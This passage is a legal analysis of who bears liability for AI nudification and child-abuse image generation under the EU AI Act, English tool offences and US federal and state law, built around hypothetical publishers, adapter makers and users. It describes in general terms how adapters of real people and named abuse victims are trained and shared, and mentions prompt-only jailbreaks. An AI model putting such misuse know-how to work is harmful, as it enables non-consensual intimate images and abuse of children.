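Article 2(12) of the AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from most of the Act, except for systems that fall under Article 5, high-risk systems and systems with transparency duties. The 2026 regulation amended other paragraphs of Article 2 but not this one. A publisher who gives away a complete system, even under the most permissive licence, therefore has the same duties under the ban as one who sells it.

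A related limit does help some volunteers, because placing a system on the market means supplying it for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even if free of charge. A company that gives a model away to attract customers for its paid service is probably engaged in commercial activity, while a student who posts an adapter for other hobbyists probably isn't, whatever the licence.

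An early release date gives a provider little protection from the new prohibitions in Article 5. For high-risk systems, the regulation lets a provider keep supplying further units of a design that it lawfully introduced before the deadline. Recital 39, which explains this rule, treats each later unit as placed on the market by the provider. Article 5 has no such grace period. It is not certain that a download counts as a unit, but a company that still offers a 2024 system for download should assume that the new prohibitions apply.

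### Private users are mostly outside the ban

Paragraph 1a(b) prohibits using a system only where "the deployer" uses it for the purpose of generating the prohibited material. Recital 12 excludes accidental results. It also protects a deployer who uses a poorly safeguarded system for something lawful, since the missing safeguards are the provider's responsibility. A deployer who bypasses good safeguards, or misuses a system designed for something else, breaks the ban.

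Soares reports that the agreement would bar users from intentionally creating such content. This would apply to a studio that makes fake nudes for sale, but not to most people at home, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using a system in a personal, non-professional activity. D made one picture, kept it, and had no professional reason for making it, so the ban does not work as a creation offence for D. An authority might argue that violating somebody else's privacy is not purely personal, but the definition contrasts personal with professional activity. If D lived in France, neither the AI Act nor the French criminal provision on deepfakes would cover what D did.

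Where a member state has a creation offence, recital 15 allows prosecutors to use it alongside the ban. If the penalty under the AI Act is criminal in nature, they must respect the rule against punishing someone twice for the same conduct.

### How the drafts became the final text

Spain brought the proposal to the Council, which represents national governments. The Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects the governments' reactions from February. Belgium supported the aim but did not want the proposal to delay the rest of the package, which postponed other parts of the AI Act. Ireland asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences, and Slovenia warned against duplicating existing law. Finland opposed adding new prohibitions, arguing that they would slow the package and make the law less predictable.

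The Council adopted its position on 13 March 2026 and Parliament followed about two weeks later. Slaughter and May's *AI omnibus update* (2026), a law firm's note, describes the two positions on the whole package as broadly aligned, with some important exceptions. Parliament's version of this ban would not have applied to systems with "effective safety measures", as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* explains. Seck and Maier found that the Council's proposal likewise prohibited only systems without effective safeguards, but they complained that neither draft gave enough detail about what would suffice.

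Negotiators reached agreement on 7 May. The final text requires "reasonable and adequate" measures, and recital 12 gives the examples and the comparison with the state of the art. This partly answers the complaint. But Seck and Maier had also wanted providers to explain their safeguards in enough detail for outside experts to test them, and the new paragraphs do not require this. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, members approved the whole package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

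### Objections to the ban

The sharpest criticism came from groups that usually want the EU to regulate AI more strictly. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by the digital-rights network EDRi and eight other organisations, accepts that the harm is severe but argues that the ban is too broad. Its wording could affect consensual adult material, sex workers, sexual health information and security research, and nervous companies might filter far more than the law requires. EDRi also objects to making a provider liable merely because other people can jailbreak or adapt a general-purpose system. (Jailbreaking means getting round a model's restrictions, often just by wording a request cleverly.)

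In recital 14, lawmakers defend the ban as a justified limit on freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business. They note that it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, excludes consensual material and, for systems with other purposes, requires only reasonable and adequate measures. This is a fair answer to the claim that the ban threatens sexual expression as such, but it is less convincing about over-filtering. A system usually cannot tell whether the woman in an uploaded photograph has agreed, so the easiest way to comply is to refuse all nudity. Checking consent properly could mean collecting identity documents, which Seck and Maier consider a particular privacy risk for sex workers.

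The text only partly adopts EDRi's position on jailbreaking. The second test does not cover the result of a significant technical modification by somebody else, but it does cover a jailbreak that uses only words. If such a jailbreak is foreseeable and works repeatedly, the provider has to show that its safeguards were still adequate. This is harsher on a publisher of weights than on a hosted service, which can update its defences.

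EDRi's complaint about haste has more force. The Grok scandal began in late December 2025, and negotiators settled the wording less than five months later, as part of a package meant to simplify the AI Act. Article 112 of the Act already provided for a yearly review of the prohibited practices. Lawmakers mention that review in recital 10 and call the amendment necessary, but they do not explain there or in recital 14 why they bypassed it. Speed alone does not make a law bad, but here it left phrases such as "significant technical modification" to be clarified in guidelines that were not final when the ban began to apply.

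Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, points out that the February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices do not cover the new bans. On 2 December, the European Commission announced draft guidelines on the new prohibitions in a press release, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, and invited comments until 8 January 2027. Developers therefore had to comply for at least the first month without settled guidance.

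### Fines and the authorities that impose them

The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the limit is the higher figure for most companies but the lower one for small and medium-sized enterprises. "Small mid-caps", the next size up, get the lower figure for some other infringements but not for this one. A medium-sized company with a turnover of €50 million therefore faces at most €3.5 million, but if it hires enough people to become a small mid-cap, its maximum rises to €35 million.

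Euronews (2026) notes that oversight extends to developers outside Europe who offer their services to people in the EU. In this respect the ban reaches further than section 66I, whose rule about acts abroad does not cover American companies. But a company in the EU may still develop a system that it cannot sell there and supply it elsewhere, as EDRi complains.

The Commission's AI Office and national authorities share enforcement of the ban. The AI Office has exclusive responsibility in two cases: when the same company or corporate group developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model, and when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. It can inspect premises, demand access to a system and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. National authorities deal with most other systems, including nudify services built on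 another company's model. The hardest cases will therefore usually fall to national authorities, some of which have barely been set up.

Member states should have designated their authorities by 2 August 2025. In June 2026 Soares counted only eight that had, and an official at Luxembourg's data protection authority told her that even a designated body could not act until its parliament had passed the necessary law. A press release from the Austrian Green party (Grüne, 2026) reported that by late November only Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had no authority. The release was about a letter in which 81 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to start investigating on the first day instead of waiting for complaints. Belgium's telecoms regulator was likely to take on the job, but The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reported that parliament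 had not yet set a date to vote on the law.

*EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU on the afternoon the ban began, citing research commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament. Together the sites had received more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. The tenth site, which appeared to be offline, was governed by Estonian law. One afternoon is too short to judge a ban, but the sites' operators had known the date since July and evidently did not expect enforcement on the first day.

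The Commission's first step was to send questions to Google, Apple and Meta under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to the Commission, individuals and organisations can also complain to the authorities, or enforce the ban in court without waiting for a regulator to act.

### Applying the ban to A

A published its weights together with an output filter. A filter needs software to run it, so A's release may well count as a system. If A had published the weights alone, the release would have been more dangerous, but A would have had a better argument that Article 5 did not apply. This gives developers a bad incentive to leave out filters, which the final guidelines could weaken by explaining how much software turns a model into a system.

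If A's release is a system, its intended purpose does not bring it under the ban, because A neither designed nor advertised it for sexual images and its licence forbids them. The second test is harder for A, which knows that people have misused earlier open-weight models and so can hardly call misuse unforeseeable. Reproducibility depends on what the model can do with the filter off and nothing added. A removed most sexual images from the training data, and D needed B's adapter to depict this particular woman. If the model produces intimate images of identifiable people only with an adapter like B's, A can argue that the outcome requires a significant technical modification.

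Suppose instead that testers switched off the filter, supplied an ordinary photograph and regularly obtained an intimate image of the person in it. A would then have to rely on its safeguards. The filter and the licence would do little to help A's case. The cleaned training data would be its best evidence, but the testers' results would suggest that the cleaning was not enough.

B and D are probably outside the ban. B gave away an adapter as a hobbyist, which is neither a system nor, probably, a commercial supply, and D is not a deployer. Of the three, only A might be pursued by a European regulator, although A did the most to prevent the picture. A can improve its position considerably by testing the model with the filter off before release, keeping the results and giving the public an address for reporting misuse. If the woman found the picture and wrote to that address, A would have to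 consider whether to keep offering the same file.

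## How far can United States law reach a model's publisher?

No federal statute on intimate images of adults covers what D did in private or what A supplied. If A is an American company, it faces more legal risk from the states. But the First Amendment's protection of speech limits what a state can prohibit, and courts have only begun to apply it to image generators.

### Federal law follows the published image

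The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without their consent. It covers real images and "digital forgeries", which are realistic fakes. For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher meant to cause harm or that publication did cause it, and the maximum sentence is two years. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime. Since May 2026, the Act has required platforms that carry users' posts to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted.

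The Act does not apply to D, who published nothing, or to A, because a file of weights is not an intimate image. Fortune (2026) notes that American laws on sexual deepfakes typically penalise the users of the tools rather than their makers.

If the picture had shown a real child, federal law would have applied earlier. It punishes producing, receiving and possessing CSAM, which includes a picture altered to show an identifiable child in sexual conduct. These offences still concern images, so to charge A, a prosecutor would have to argue that A helped D commit one.

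The DEFIANCE Act, one of two bills before Congress that would add civil claims, would let people sue over sexual deepfakes that depict them. The Senate passed it unanimously on 13 January 2026, during the uproar over Grok, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026). Six months later the House had not voted, as Riverfront Times' *The Senate Passed a Deepfake Bill in January* reported. The bill covers anyone who produces, distributes or solicits a deepfake, or possesses one intending to distribute it. Claimants could recover up to $250,000 in damages and would have ten years to sue. On that description, the bill would let the woman sue D but not A.

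The NO FAKES Act would give everyone a federal right over their own voice and visual likeness. S&P Global (2026) reported that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in June. The 2025 version of the bill also covered products primarily designed to make unauthorised replicas of specific people, a description that fits B's adapter far better than A's model.

### States that look at the tool's purpose

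Tennessee has the closest American equivalent to section 46A, the English offence covering tools that generate CSAM. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 741* (2025) made it a crime to knowingly possess, distribute or produce software "designed for the purpose of" creating sexual material that includes a minor. Tennessee Courts list it as Public Chapter 257, in effect since 1 July 2025. Producing such software is a Class B felony, which in Tennessee carries eight to thirty years in prison, compared with a maximum of five years for the English offence.

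A Tennessee court decides what a tool is for by considering the defendant's statements, any illegal material found with the tool, the tool's instructions and advertising, expert testimony and the tool's real lawful uses, according to PolicyRisk's *Tennessee SB 0741*. A general-purpose model has many lawful uses, and A never designed it for images of children, so A should be safe. Tennessee's list gives a developer a better idea of what evidence to keep than the English section, which lists no such factors.

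The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, requires more. It prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing, or helping to produce, CSAM or unlawful sexual deepfakes. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, through civil penalties, and must first allow sixty days to fix the problem. Baroness Kidron's complaint that the British CSAM offence is too narrow applies better to the Texas Act. A seller could add a harmless feature and argue that the intent was no longer "sole", though a judge might well reject that argument if nobody used the feature.

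California has concentrated on the businesses that serve deepfake sites. Its AB 621, also in force since January 2026, extends civil liability to anyone who knowingly facilitates sexual deepfakes or recklessly aids or abets them. The law presumes a violation if a company provides a service that a deepfake pornography site needs and continues to do so for more than thirty days after receiving evidence of what the site does. This presumption fits a payment processor or a web host, which can cut the site off, better than it fits A. If E, the company that built a nudify website on A's model, already has its own copy of the weights, A has no continuing service to withdraw. A paid licence with regular updates would weaken that argument.

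### Minnesota's ban on nudification technology

MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology* reports that Minnesota was the first state to ban nudification technology outright, after Texas and California had passed laws aimed at nudification operators. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, application, software, program or other service from letting a user "access, download, or use" it to nudify an image, and from nudifying an image on a user's behalf. Nudifying means altering or generating an image to show an intimate part not shown in an original image of an identifiable individual, so realistically that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to that individual.

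The law's text requires neither knowledge nor intention, and consent makes no difference, so an app's owner would be in breach even if a woman used the app to undress a photograph of herself. The law creates no crime, but the attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. A thousand unlawful downloads could in theory cost a publisher $500 million. The person depicted can also sue for punitive damages and up to three times her actual losses.

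The word "download" suggests that legislators were thinking of software that people run themselves, and a court could easily treat a packaged model as software. The first of A's two arguments would be that D edited no photograph, because D typed a request and loaded an adapter. That argument is not very strong, since the definition covers generated pictures and the photographs B used for training could serve as the originals.

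A's better argument relies on the exemption for software that requires "technical skill" from its user. The statute defines this as the "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill and judgment" in directing, shaping or controlling the output. The exemption presumably protects ordinary photo editors, which a patient artist can use to paint a convincing nude. A could point out that D had to find the model and the adapter, install software and run it without the filter. The state could reply that none of this shaped the picture, and that once everything was installed D only had to type a sentence. The exemption also creates an odd incentive, because a publisher gets a better defence by making a model difficult to use than by adding safeguards against misuse.

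xAI, the company behind Grok, sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that a federal judge refused to suspend the law on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. He did not discuss whether the law was likely to be constitutional. On 2 October the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit, which includes Minnesota, put the law on hold while xAI appeals, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) adds that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. Neither order settles anything about the law's validity.

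Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reports that the Justice Department has also intervened, taking no position on suspending Minnesota's law but arguing that it reaches further than federal law and warning that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry.

### What a person may keep at home

The constitutional limits on punishing private images begin with *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969). Police looking for evidence of illegal bookmaking had found obscene films in Robert Stanley's bedroom. Obscenity is a narrow legal category, roughly sexual material that is patently offensive and has no serious value. The First Amendment does not protect its sale, but the US Supreme Court held that a state could not punish Stanley merely for possessing it at home. The Court rejected Georgia's arguments that such films might lead to sexual crime and that a ban on possession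 made the ban on distribution easier to enforce.

In 1990 the Court made an exception for CSAM, because making it abuses a real child and buyers keep the trade going. Congress later banned pictures that only appeared to show a child, including computer-generated ones. The Court struck down that ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), saying that an image made without any child "records no crime and creates no victims by its production". It rejected the government's arguments that abusers might use virtual images to groom children or feed their own desires, and that convincing fakes would make real cases harder to prove. The Court did not rule on a separate provision about altered pictures of identifiable children, because nobody had challenged it, but noted that such pictures affect the interests of real people.

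Congress responded in 2003 by creating an offence that covers only obscene images of minors, whether or not the minors exist. Prosecutors used it against Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man arrested in 2024. They alleged that he had used Stable Diffusion to create thousands of realistic images of young children. The Independent reported that investigators found more than 13,000 AI-generated images on his devices, many of them CSAM. Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing such images, and with sending them to a child under sixteen.

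A federal judge dismissed the possession charge in 2025, and the government appealed. On 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the appeals court for Wisconsin, Illinois and Indiana, upheld the dismissal. According to LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the court reasoned that *Stanley* and *Ashcroft* control the case and that the Supreme Court had already rejected every justification the government offered. PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally* notes that the panel was unanimous and that the ruling concerns images that do not depict a particular child.

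The ruling covers only possession. Anderegg had also claimed a right to produce obscene material at home, but the production charge was not part of the government's appeal. A person who runs a generator makes a file and possesses it at the same moment, so the punishment may differ greatly depending on whether the prosecutor charges production or possession. It seems strange to protect keeping a picture but not making it in private. Protecting private production would be just as awkward, because people who generate such images in bulk would be protected until they shared one.

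In another appeal, Eddie Seaton, who had been convicted of receiving obscene anime pictures of children, argued that no real child appeared in them. The Eighth Circuit rejected this argument in 2025 because the First Amendment does not protect obscene images "regardless of whether the images depict real or fictional children", according to Hall Approved's *United States v. Eddie Seaton*. The two decisions are compatible if *Stanley* protects keeping an image at home but not obtaining it from somebody else. A person who generates an image on a disconnected laptop has not obtained it from anyone, so an open-weight model gives a defendant the strongest version of Stanley's argument.

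D's picture differs from Anderegg's because it shows a real woman. Her interest in her own likeness resembles that of the identifiable children whom *Ashcroft* set apart. In 2020 the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a law against sharing private sexual images without consent, partly to protect privacy. If a state went further and punished making a picture like D's in private, as England does, it would have a good argument from the woman's privacy, but the defendant would have a good argument from *Stanley*. The US Supreme Court has not had to choose between these arguments.

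A publisher cannot be an accessory to what a user does at home if the Constitution protects that conduct. But if it protects only possession, a prosecutor can still allege that the publisher helped with production.

### Whether weights are speech

American courts have treated computer source code as speech since the disputes over encryption software in the 1990s, because programmers use code to exchange ideas. This reasoning applies less well to a model's weights, which are billions of numbers that people don't read as they read source code. But researchers do study weights to learn how models work, and releasing them communicates the result of research in a way that a written summary cannot.

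A different argument is that pictures are speech regardless of what made them, so if a state may not ban a picture, it should not be able to get the same result by banning the means of drawing it. xAI relies on a case in which the Supreme Court held that a special tax on ink and paper violated the freedom of the press.

In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office answers that the state regulates what a tool does. It points out that xAI calls its generator a "tool" and a "product" and describes the output as images that users create. It also cites three appeals court decisions. In 2001 the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting code that decrypted DVDs, because the order targeted the code's function. In 2024 another court compared selling such tools to selling lock picks for breaking into a bookshop,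 and distinguished that from reading the books. The third decision, from 2026, held that code for 3D-printing guns was not expressive.

Courts examine a restriction based on the content of speech more closely than a restriction on function. A restriction on function must serve a substantial public interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. A restriction based on content must usually be the least restrictive way of serving a compelling interest, and few laws pass that test.

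The state's precedents are useful but less comparable than they look. A government can object to a lock pick because it opens doors, or to a printer because it makes guns, regardless of what anybody expressed. A nudification law, however, applies to a tool because of what its pictures show. Minnesota replies that nudity is not inherently expressive and that the law applies regardless of any message in the image. This argument is convincing for a website that only undresses people in images, but less convincing for a general model, where the same weights produce both prohibited and lawful pictures.

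MPR News (2026) asked its listeners whether the rights at stake belong to the technology company, the person writing the prompt or the person receiving the result. Minnesota argues that xAI cannot defend its users' right to nudify people, because xAI forbids the practice and has sued some users for it. A would have the same difficulty, since its licence bans sexual images of real people. It could more plausibly assert the rights of its lawful users, who would lose the model if A withdrew it to avoid the penalties.

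The most vulnerable feature of Minnesota's law is its lack of a consent exception. The state has a strong interest in stopping fake nudes of unwilling people, as xAI concedes, but the ban also covers images that the person depicted wanted. A version with a consent exception and some requirement of knowledge or purpose would be considerably easier to defend under either test.

### When supplying a product counts as helping

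If a user commits a crime or a civil wrong, the publisher's liability depends on the law of aiding and abetting. Under federal criminal law, an accessory must intend to facilitate the offence. The Supreme Court has recently applied similar principles to companies with very many customers.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a victim of an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding terrorism, because the companies knew that the group used their services to recruit. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It said that aiding means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", and that the companies had treated Islamic State like any other user. The more remote the help, the more deliberate it has to be to count as aiding. In 2025 the Court applied the same approach to American gun manufacturers,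 whom Mexico accused of helping to arm its drug cartels, and again found no aiding.

*Cox Communications v. Sony Music*, decided on 25 March 2026, concerned an internet provider that kept serving subscribers after record companies had reported them for copying music. The Court held that a provider is liable for a customer's copyright infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement". Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* explains that one can prove this intent by showing either that the provider induced the infringement or that it sold a service tailored to it. Knowledge that some customers infringe is not enough, and internet access has too many lawful uses to count as tailored.

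The law firm Knobbe Martens expects the decision to matter for generative AI services. By analogy, the test would favour A, which neither encouraged anybody to make intimate images nor tailored its model to them. But *Cox* interprets copyright law and does not prevent a state from writing a stricter rule about sexual images, as California did by including reckless help. Justice Sotomayor agreed with the outcome but would have kept other routes to liability open, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

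Unlike an internet provider, which can disconnect a customer, the publisher of an open-weight model cannot cut off a user who has downloaded it. This makes the publisher's help more remote after release, which favours the publisher under *Taamneh*, but it also means that the decision to release was the publisher's last chance to prevent misuse.

### Why Section 230 may not help

Section 230 of the *Communications Decency Act*, passed in 1996, bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. A person defamed on a social network can therefore usually sue the author but not the network. Section 230 has never applied to federal criminal law, but it can override inconsistent state laws. Minnesota's statute expressly leaves Section 230 intact.

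The protection does not cover information that the service is itself responsible, even "in part", for creating or developing. When a hosted generator turns a short prompt into a detailed picture, the user supplies the idea and the company's model produces nearly everything visible, so it is hard to call the picture wholly somebody else's. A company can reply that its system is a neutral tool that carries out instructions, and the Supreme Court has not settled the question.

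If the user is the sole creator of the images, Section 230 is more likely to protect the company, but the company has a weaker First Amendment claim that the images are its own speech. A company that is partly the speaker has the opposite problem. xAI describes the output as images that users create, which helps it with Section 230, but Minnesota has already quoted that description in its First Amendment argument.

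A is in a different position because it does not run the model for D. A wrote no part of the picture, and no online service carried the picture. Section 230 still offers A little protection, because a claim against A would concern the weights, which are A's own product and not information from someone else. A host such as C, which stores files that others upload, is closer to what Congress meant to protect.

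### Comparing A with a seller of nudification software

Suppose another developer, F, publishes nearly the same weights as A in an easy-to-use installer, on a web page that promises to undress any woman in a photograph.

| | A's general-purpose model | F's model |
|---|---|---|
| **Take It Down Act** | Does not apply | Applies only if F publishes images of real people, for example as samples |
| **Minnesota** (on hold) | Open to dispute, mainly over technical skill | Clearly prohibited, including the advertising |
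| **Tennessee**, images of children | Not designed for them | Depends on whether F designed it for images of minors |
| **Texas** | No such intent | Probably prohibited, unless F had another real purpose |
| **California** | Unlikely | Likely, if F's users make or share deepfakes and F was at least reckless |
| **Aiding a user** | Knowledge in general is not enough | Strong evidence of inducement and tailoring |

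F's marketing is the most important fact in this table. It is strong evidence of the intent that Texas requires, and it is the inducement that was missing in *Cox*. It would not be enough in Tennessee, because a promise to undress women does not show that F designed the model for images of minors. The First Amendment gives F little help, because it does not protect an offer to assist with something unlawful. But states differ on whether it is unlawful to privately make a nude image from a stranger's photograph, and in many of them F could argue that it advertised a product for making lawful pictures.

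Only Minnesota's law poses a serious risk to A without evidence of a bad purpose, and a court has put that law on hold. In the other states, A's main task is to avoid creating such evidence. A sales email offering E a version of the model better suited to E's website would do more damage than years of general reports about misuse, because it would show A choosing to help a particular customer whose aim it knew.

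## What changes when someone fine-tunes a released model?

A can say that it built a general tool and that strangers misused it. Someone who fine-tunes A's model is in a weaker position, because fine-tuning means choosing what the model should get better at. That choice leaves evidence in the training pictures, the file name and the page advertising the model. Fine-tuning also fits the wording of the English tool offences in sections 66I and 46A, which apply to a person who makes or adapts a thing for the prohibited use. The fine-tuner is the easiest party to treat as a toolmaker, provided the prosecution can show what the fine-tuning was for.

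### Counting models of real people

Hawkins and colleagues tried to count such models by reading what their makers had written about them. They first collected the names, tags, descriptions and download counts of every model on Civitai tagged "Celebrity". These 34,439 models, four-fifths of them adapters, had been downloaded about 14.9 million times since November 2022. Almost half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one model, and one had uploaded 975.

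The researchers then searched Civitai and Hugging Face for derivatives of two popular base model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux. They discarded those with few users and labelled the other 15,349 by hand. Just over 2,000 were built to depict an identifiable person, and 96 per cent of those depicted women. The 96 per cent figure comes from the labelled sample, not all 34,439 models, but 97 of the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models also depicted women.

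Training an adapter takes few photographs and little time, so a tool offence can apply to hobbyists as well as businesses.

For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no images, so they had to infer each model's purpose from its name and tags. About 14.5 per cent of the "Celebrity" models carried the tag "sexy", but only 77 carried "nude" and 46 "nsfw". These low counts are weak evidence that few models were meant for explicit images, because Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid explicit tags. The researchers also could not tell from a download what the user went on to make.

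*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) reports a similar total using a different label. In January 2025, 33,804 of the 221,304 adapters on Civitai were flagged as models of real people. This supports the estimate of how many likeness models the site held but adds no evidence about their purpose.

### What later counts can and cannot tell us

Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, so the earlier totals are out of date. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) searched eight sites for models whose makers advertised them for uses that the sites' rules prohibit or restrict. By 31 May 2026 it had found 23,947 such models, including 22,806 adapters, but classed only 935 as models for depicting real people.

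The figures of 34,000 and under 1,000 do not show that the number of likeness models fell, because Wang and colleagues searched for 99 keywords, such as "nudify", and would have missed an adapter that carries only a woman's name. They also counted copies and versions separately. An earlier search by Kamachee and colleagues was too broad. It found over 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face, but used search terms as ordinary as "realistic".

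Some of the banned models survived elsewhere. Kamachee and colleagues describe an organised effort to re-upload more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that people on the message board 4chan briefly shared more of these tools in July and August 2025. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) followed one 4chan board for 41 days in early 2026 and found links to 864 adapters that each reproduced a particular person and that their publishers described as sexual. None of these studies repeated Hawkins and colleagues' method, so they don't show how many likeness models remain in circulation.

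### Models of named victims

The purpose is much clearer in the models that the Internet Watch Foundation has found. In *AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse a 'stark vision of the future'* (2024), the Foundation reported that offenders were sharing models of more than 100 victims of child sexual abuse. The Independent reports that a dark web forum user had shared a web page linking to models of 128 named victims.

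Offenders already collected and traded pictures of particular victims. The foundation's *The horror and the heartbreak* explains that they now use those collections to train adapters, which can generate images of the victim in any scene the user asks for. One victim, whom the foundation calls Olivia, escaped her abuser in 2013 and is now in her twenties. An adapter for making new images of her was available for free.

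The figure of 128 is the number of victims on one web page, not an estimate of how many such models exist, how often people download them or how many images they have produced. But it does establish that people build and share adapters specifically for this crime, which tags on a public site could not have shown.

### An adapter trained to produce CSAM

Suppose a man trains an adapter on abuse images of one child and gives it to another offender. Strictly speaking, he has made a new file and left A's model unchanged. If he merges the adapter into the model and saves the result, he has adapted A's model in the ordinary sense. Section 46A covers both making and adapting, so the difference gives him no defence once the section is in force.

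Someone who fine-tunes a model on abuse images is also guilty under older law. He must have had the training images, and since *Bowden* an English court can treat downloading such an image as making it. Someone who only possesses the fine-tuned model is harder to prosecute without section 46A, because he may have no abuse images, only a file that can produce them. The section's new possession offence would cover him.

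The source of the training pictures matters less under section 46A than under the older law. A man who trains an adapter on school photographs of his neighbour's daughter, intending to make abuse images of her, has the prohibited purpose even though every photograph was lawful. The prosecution would need other evidence of his intent, such as his messages or the images he went on to make. Olivia's present age would not help someone who made an adapter of her, because the offence depends on whether the images show a child.

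In each of these examples, A has only published the base model. If the offender distributes a merged file, nearly all the information in it may come from A's training. But section 46A is about purpose, which the offender chose.

### An adapter trained only on clothed photographs

B's adapter is a harder case. It reproduces a real woman's appearance, and the question under section 66I is whether a reasonable person would consider that B made it for generating intimate images. The fact that the photographs were clothed gives B limited help, because an adapter can learn a person's face and body shape from ordinary pictures while the base model, or a second adapter, supplies the nudity. Someone who wanted to make intimate images might use the same photographs as a fan.

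The model file may contain better evidence. Training software often stores the captions of the training pictures in it, and Wagner and Cetinic extracted these captions from many of the 40,000 most downloaded models on Civitai. About half of the models with readable captions had at least one sexual tag. If B's captions mention only dresses and backgrounds, they support B's account of the photographs. Explicit captions would suggest that B had used other pictures too, but they would not prove it. Many hobbyists use software to caption their pictures automatically. This software makes mistakes, and its vocabulary comes from an anime image board and includes many explicit terms. A court should look at the pictures themselves if the police can recover them.

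B's choice of base model could also matter. Training the adapter for a general model such as A's is consistent with many purposes, but it is much harder to explain training it for a derivative that people use almost entirely for pornography.

A customer's order may be the clearest evidence of B's purpose. If a customer asks B for an adapter of a colleague and says what it is for, B can hardly argue that the purpose was innocent. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) examined Civitai's bounties, which are rewards users offer for work they want done, and found that most were for adapters. Wang and colleagues found one operation, spread over 668 models and three sites, that had completed 914 commissions.

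The customer's liability is less obvious, because section 66F punishes asking for an intimate image and an adapter is not an image. A prosecutor would probably have to charge the customer with encouraging B's offence under section 66I, which carries a higher maximum sentence than asking for an image.

None of these studies shows how often people use an adapter like B's for sexual images, which is what a court would most like to know. Hawkins and colleagues could not see what users generated, and Cui and colleagues studied a board where people go to request sexual images. On the available evidence, clothed photographs and a neutral description should not be enough to convict B, but a suggestive sample picture or a single revealing message might be.

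### Two lawful files and one unlawful picture

In a third case, an actor lets a film studio train an adapter on her face, and the studio releases it so that fans can make posters. Another developer publishes a model that makes pornography of invented adults, which section 66I does not prohibit. D downloads both and uses them together to make an intimate image of the actor.

Neither the studio nor the developer adapted anything for the prohibited use. Either could lose that argument through its own conduct, for example if the developer advertised how well its model worked with celebrity adapters. Without such conduct, D is the only person who combined the two capabilities.

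D created the image and is guilty under section 66E. The argument that D also adapted a tool just by loading two files is weak, because the combination disappears when D closes the program. If loading the files counted as making a generator, almost anyone who used an adapter at home to commit the six-month offence of creating an image would also commit the three-year offence of making a tool. A customer who got the same picture from a website would face only the six-month offence, and it is hard to see why Parliament would have wanted that difference.

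A merged model, by contrast, is a lasting thing that D made, and publishing it would be supply. Merging seems uncommon. Among the 23,163 models whose method of development Wang and colleagues could identify, 211 were merged, and only 63 of those explicitly reported merging adapters into a full model. The position is less clear for a settings file that tells the software to load both models. The file contains no weights, but it is information in electronic form and could facilitate the creation of the image, so a person who shares one for that purpose might be supplying a generator made entirely of lawful parts.

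### Who modified the model last?

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues place liability for aiding mainly on whoever last modified the model, because the base model's developer is further removed from the user who commits the crime and it is therefore harder to establish that the developer helped. If the original developer also made the later changes, it remains the responsible party, whichever version introduced the ability to produce CSAM.

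This does not give A immunity. According to the paper, each party's contribution has to be considered, and anyone whose actions enabled the misuse may still be liable. The paper also warns researchers that the same applies to models that other people modify and republish.

"Last" also cannot be taken too literally. Suppose a furniture shop fine-tunes A's model on pictures of sofas and publishes the result, and a user generates CSAM with it. The shop modified the model last, but its fine-tuning contributed nothing to the crime. A more sensible choice would be the last person whose change made the crime easier. Even so, the shop gave the user access to a capable model, and the authors acknowledge that a start-up which merely fine-tunes one might have to pay for extensive moderation.

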